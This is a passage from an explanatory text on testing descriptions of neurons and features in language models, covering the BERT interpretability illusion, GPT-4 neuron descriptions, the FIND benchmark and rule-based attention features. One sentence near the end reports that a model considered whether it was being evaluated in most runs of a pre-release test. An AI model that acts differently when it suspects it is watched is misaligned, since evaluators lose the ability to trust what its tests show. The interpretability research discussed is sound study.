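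Learned features may be better units than neurons, but they aren't given in advance, as a program's variables are. Researchers choose how many features the autoencoder may learn and how heavily to penalize their use, and these choices can change which features it learns.

### One neuron, several meanings

Descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations misled people even before language models began to write them. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. In a set of 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these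 datasets would have reached a clear but wrong description of the neuron.

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, as the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also compared neurons with random directions, weighted sums of all the activations with weights chosen at random. Two annotators looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing whether each group came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw of sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 groups from neurons, 27 of the 33 from random directions and 4 of the 29 from random draws.

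If a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of activations, produces patterns as readily as a neuron does, finding a pattern is little evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ from one dataset to another.

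Some meaning did carry over between datasets. The researchers tracked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. For 5.9% of neuron-word pairs, the trend went the same way in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. That is about twice the share expected by chance, given how often such trends appeared in each dataset.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word are less prone to the illusion, especially when the examples come from varied sources, but concedes that it could still occur.

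### Testing predictions and causal effects

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions on inputs chosen to expose mistakes. They randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. To measure how often each neuron failed to activate on text that fit the description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 fitting words or phrases and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for words that did activate the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the description.

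Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neuron for "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and the neuron for four-digit years activated on 1959 but not on 2003. The descriptions were still far better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.56, compared with zero when they were paired with random neurons.

Within this group, the original score had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.1). The low correlation is less worrying because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1 and had little room to vary. The test was also stricter than the original claim, since it counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had described a score of 0.8 as accounting for most of a neuron's strongest activations. A description that fails this test might still be good enough for learning what activates a neuron most strongly, but it shouldn't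 be used as a detector.

Part of the trouble is that ordinary language is vague. It is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and more than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". A Daikon invariant such as x ≤ y may be false, but it is clear which values would violate it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium for descriptions.

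A description can also predict activations perfectly without explaining their effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Huang and colleagues tested for effects by replacing activations, much as Gabel and Su reversed the order of calls in programs to see whether it mattered.

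Suppose a neuron's description is "years", and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers would run the model on "The year after 2000 is", save the neuron's activation, and insert it while the model processes the 2023 prompt. If the neuron alone encodes the year, the answer should change to 2001.

Huang and colleagues ran such tests on tasks that included converting miles to kilometers, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals. They found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. Since one neuron might be too little to change an answer, they also replaced groups of neurons with similar descriptions. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. Descriptions about numbers worked somewhat better, but much worse than choosing the neurons whose activations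 best tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by that measure produced about 80% of the effect, but that 20% is hundreds of neurons.

The result suggests that finding the neuron with the right label may not be enough to edit a model. It doesn't show that the descriptions are wrong about when neurons activate. If 300 neurons all encode the year, replacing one of them may change nothing even if its description is exact.

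### Descriptions of known functions

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the method or from a neuron that has no simple description. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 functions with known behavior. Some compute numbers or alter text. Others imitate parts of a language model by responding to words related to a concept, such as road transport, or by returning facts, such as a country's capital. Some functions have deliberate exceptions, such as returning "undefined" for every South American country.

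A language model had to describe each function without seeing its code. In one setting it received a fixed set of examples, in another it chose its own inputs, and in a third it started with the examples and then experimented. These are the scores for GPT-4, the best of the four models tested:

| Function | Test of the answer | Own inputs | Fixed examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code gives nearly the right values | 33% | – | – |
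| Text | Code gives exactly the right output | 23% | – | – |
| Text | Description identifies the right example | 82% | – | – |
| Concepts | Description identifies the right example | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Facts | Description identifies the right example | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Overall, the best system that chose its own inputs failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Current models would very likely do better than GPT-4, but the two rows for text functions show a problem that doesn't depend on the model. GPT-4 described the same functions in words and in code, and scored 82% for words and 23% for code. In the test for words, a second model used the description to pick the right example out of three, so guessing would score 33% and a vague description could often succeed. Code had to reproduce the function's output on ten test inputs. Much of the apparent success of descriptions in words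 may therefore come from a lenient test.

The models also tended to miss exceptions in a small part of a function's domain. When GPT-4 chose its own inputs for concept functions, it often began with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". Testing these words gives no information about a function that responds only to arachnids, which is why providing examples helped so much. However, researchers had made the task easier by choosing the examples from lists written for each concept, so that two in every ten were relevant.

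### Rules for attention features

More recent work replaces the vague wording with rules that a program can check. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output to get the features they wanted to describe, and used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for the head's input. They then looked for rules that connect the input features to the output features.

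Two scores computed from the model's weights determine whether a pair of input features activates an output feature. The *attention score* measures how strongly a feature of the current word makes the attention head attend to a feature of an earlier word. The *value score* measures how much that earlier feature raises the output feature. If both are positive, the pair gives a *skip-gram rule*, which predicts that the output feature will be active whenever the second word appears anywhere after the first. One first-layer feature mostly follows the rule "If … then", with an attention score of 0.132 and a value score of 0.139.

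With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. The researchers kept the 100 earlier-word features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 current-word features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring each pair's influence on a small set of texts. The final description joins the best pairs with "or".

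Some features also follow *absence rules*. One of them activates at "com" when "://" came earlier, so its strongest examples suggest that it detects web addresses:

| Earlier text | Attention score from "com" | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| twitter | 0.097 | −0.007 |

An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the earlier words. If "twitter" is present, it takes attention away from "://" and contributes nothing useful, so the feature weakens. A better description is "web addresses, except those containing twitter". Someone who read only the examples that activate the feature most strongly would probably miss the exception, because it appears in examples where the feature is weak or inactive.

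More than a quarter of the features in the first layer have a distracting word of this kind, and the share rises in later layers. To check that these words lower a feature's activation, Friedman and colleagues put one to four copies of the distracting word at the start of texts that normally activate the feature. On average, the activation fell further with each copy. They also found a few features that follow counting rules, including one that becomes stronger as the word "games" is repeated.

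The researchers report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well, though less well in later layers. A list of 100 word pairs is precise, but it is closer to a lookup table than to an explanation. The rules also cover only the attention heads, and the researchers left the model's other main component, the layers of neurons between them, for later work.

Their accuracy figures are also likely to be too high for ordinary text. For each feature, the evaluation used the texts that activated it most strongly and an equal number of random texts that did not activate it. The researchers acknowledge that this favors recall over precision, since random texts are seldom similar enough to the positive examples to cause false predictions. Using equal numbers further inflates the measured precision. Suppose a rule detects 90% of a feature's activations and wrongly predicts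 activation in 2% of other texts. Its precision is 98% if half the texts activate the feature, but 31% if only 1% do, as might be typical of a specialized feature.

### Inputs that the sample leaves out

A description may also fail because the texts used to produce it are unlike those the network will process later. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simplified copies of transformers rather than verbal descriptions. The researchers trained transformers on balanced parentheses and on code completion, then simplified the activations by grouping similar ones or keeping only the directions in which the activations varied most. The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar kinds of data and less well on data that required generalization.

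Suppose a simplification discards directions along which activations vary little, and the sample contains almost no parentheses nested more than ten deep. A direction that the network uses only for deeper nesting would barely vary in the sample, so the simplification would discard it. The loss would not be visible until someone tested a more deeply nested sequence.

In some cases, the simplified model generalized better than the original network, so it would mislead anyone who used it to predict that network's mistakes. The correct parity machines extracted from faulty transformers would do the same.

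Texts collected during testing may also be unrepresentative because a model may consider whether it is being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Rerunning and altering the network

Descriptions of networks are usually easier to test than rules mined from deployed software. A bank's payment system, for example, depends on databases, clocks and other companies' servers, and nobody may rerun past transfers with one value changed. A network is a self-contained calculation, so researchers can copy it, run it on any text, record every activation and repeat the run with a single activation replaced. Missing inputs are therefore a less serious objection for networks than for most programs, because researchers can run the network on those inputs.

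The evidence partly supports this reply. Huang and colleagues exposed false descriptions by writing sentences to test them, and Friedman and colleagues confirmed absence rules by adding a single word. In FIND, GPT-4 described factual functions better when it could experiment after seeing examples than when it only saw examples (92% versus 74%).

But researchers still have to think of the right inputs. If a language model writes 1,000 sentences that fit a description and the neuron activates on all of them, the result supports the description only for sentences that model would write. Huang and colleagues found an error in the description "color-related words" that a test list with violet and pink but not magenta would have missed. Finding texts that activate a neuron but don't fit its description is even harder, because the description doesn't indicate where to look.

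Replacing an activation with one from another text may create a combination of activations that no text would produce, so the network's response may not reflect how it normally works. These experiments also require access to the network's internal values, which people outside the company that built it often don't have.
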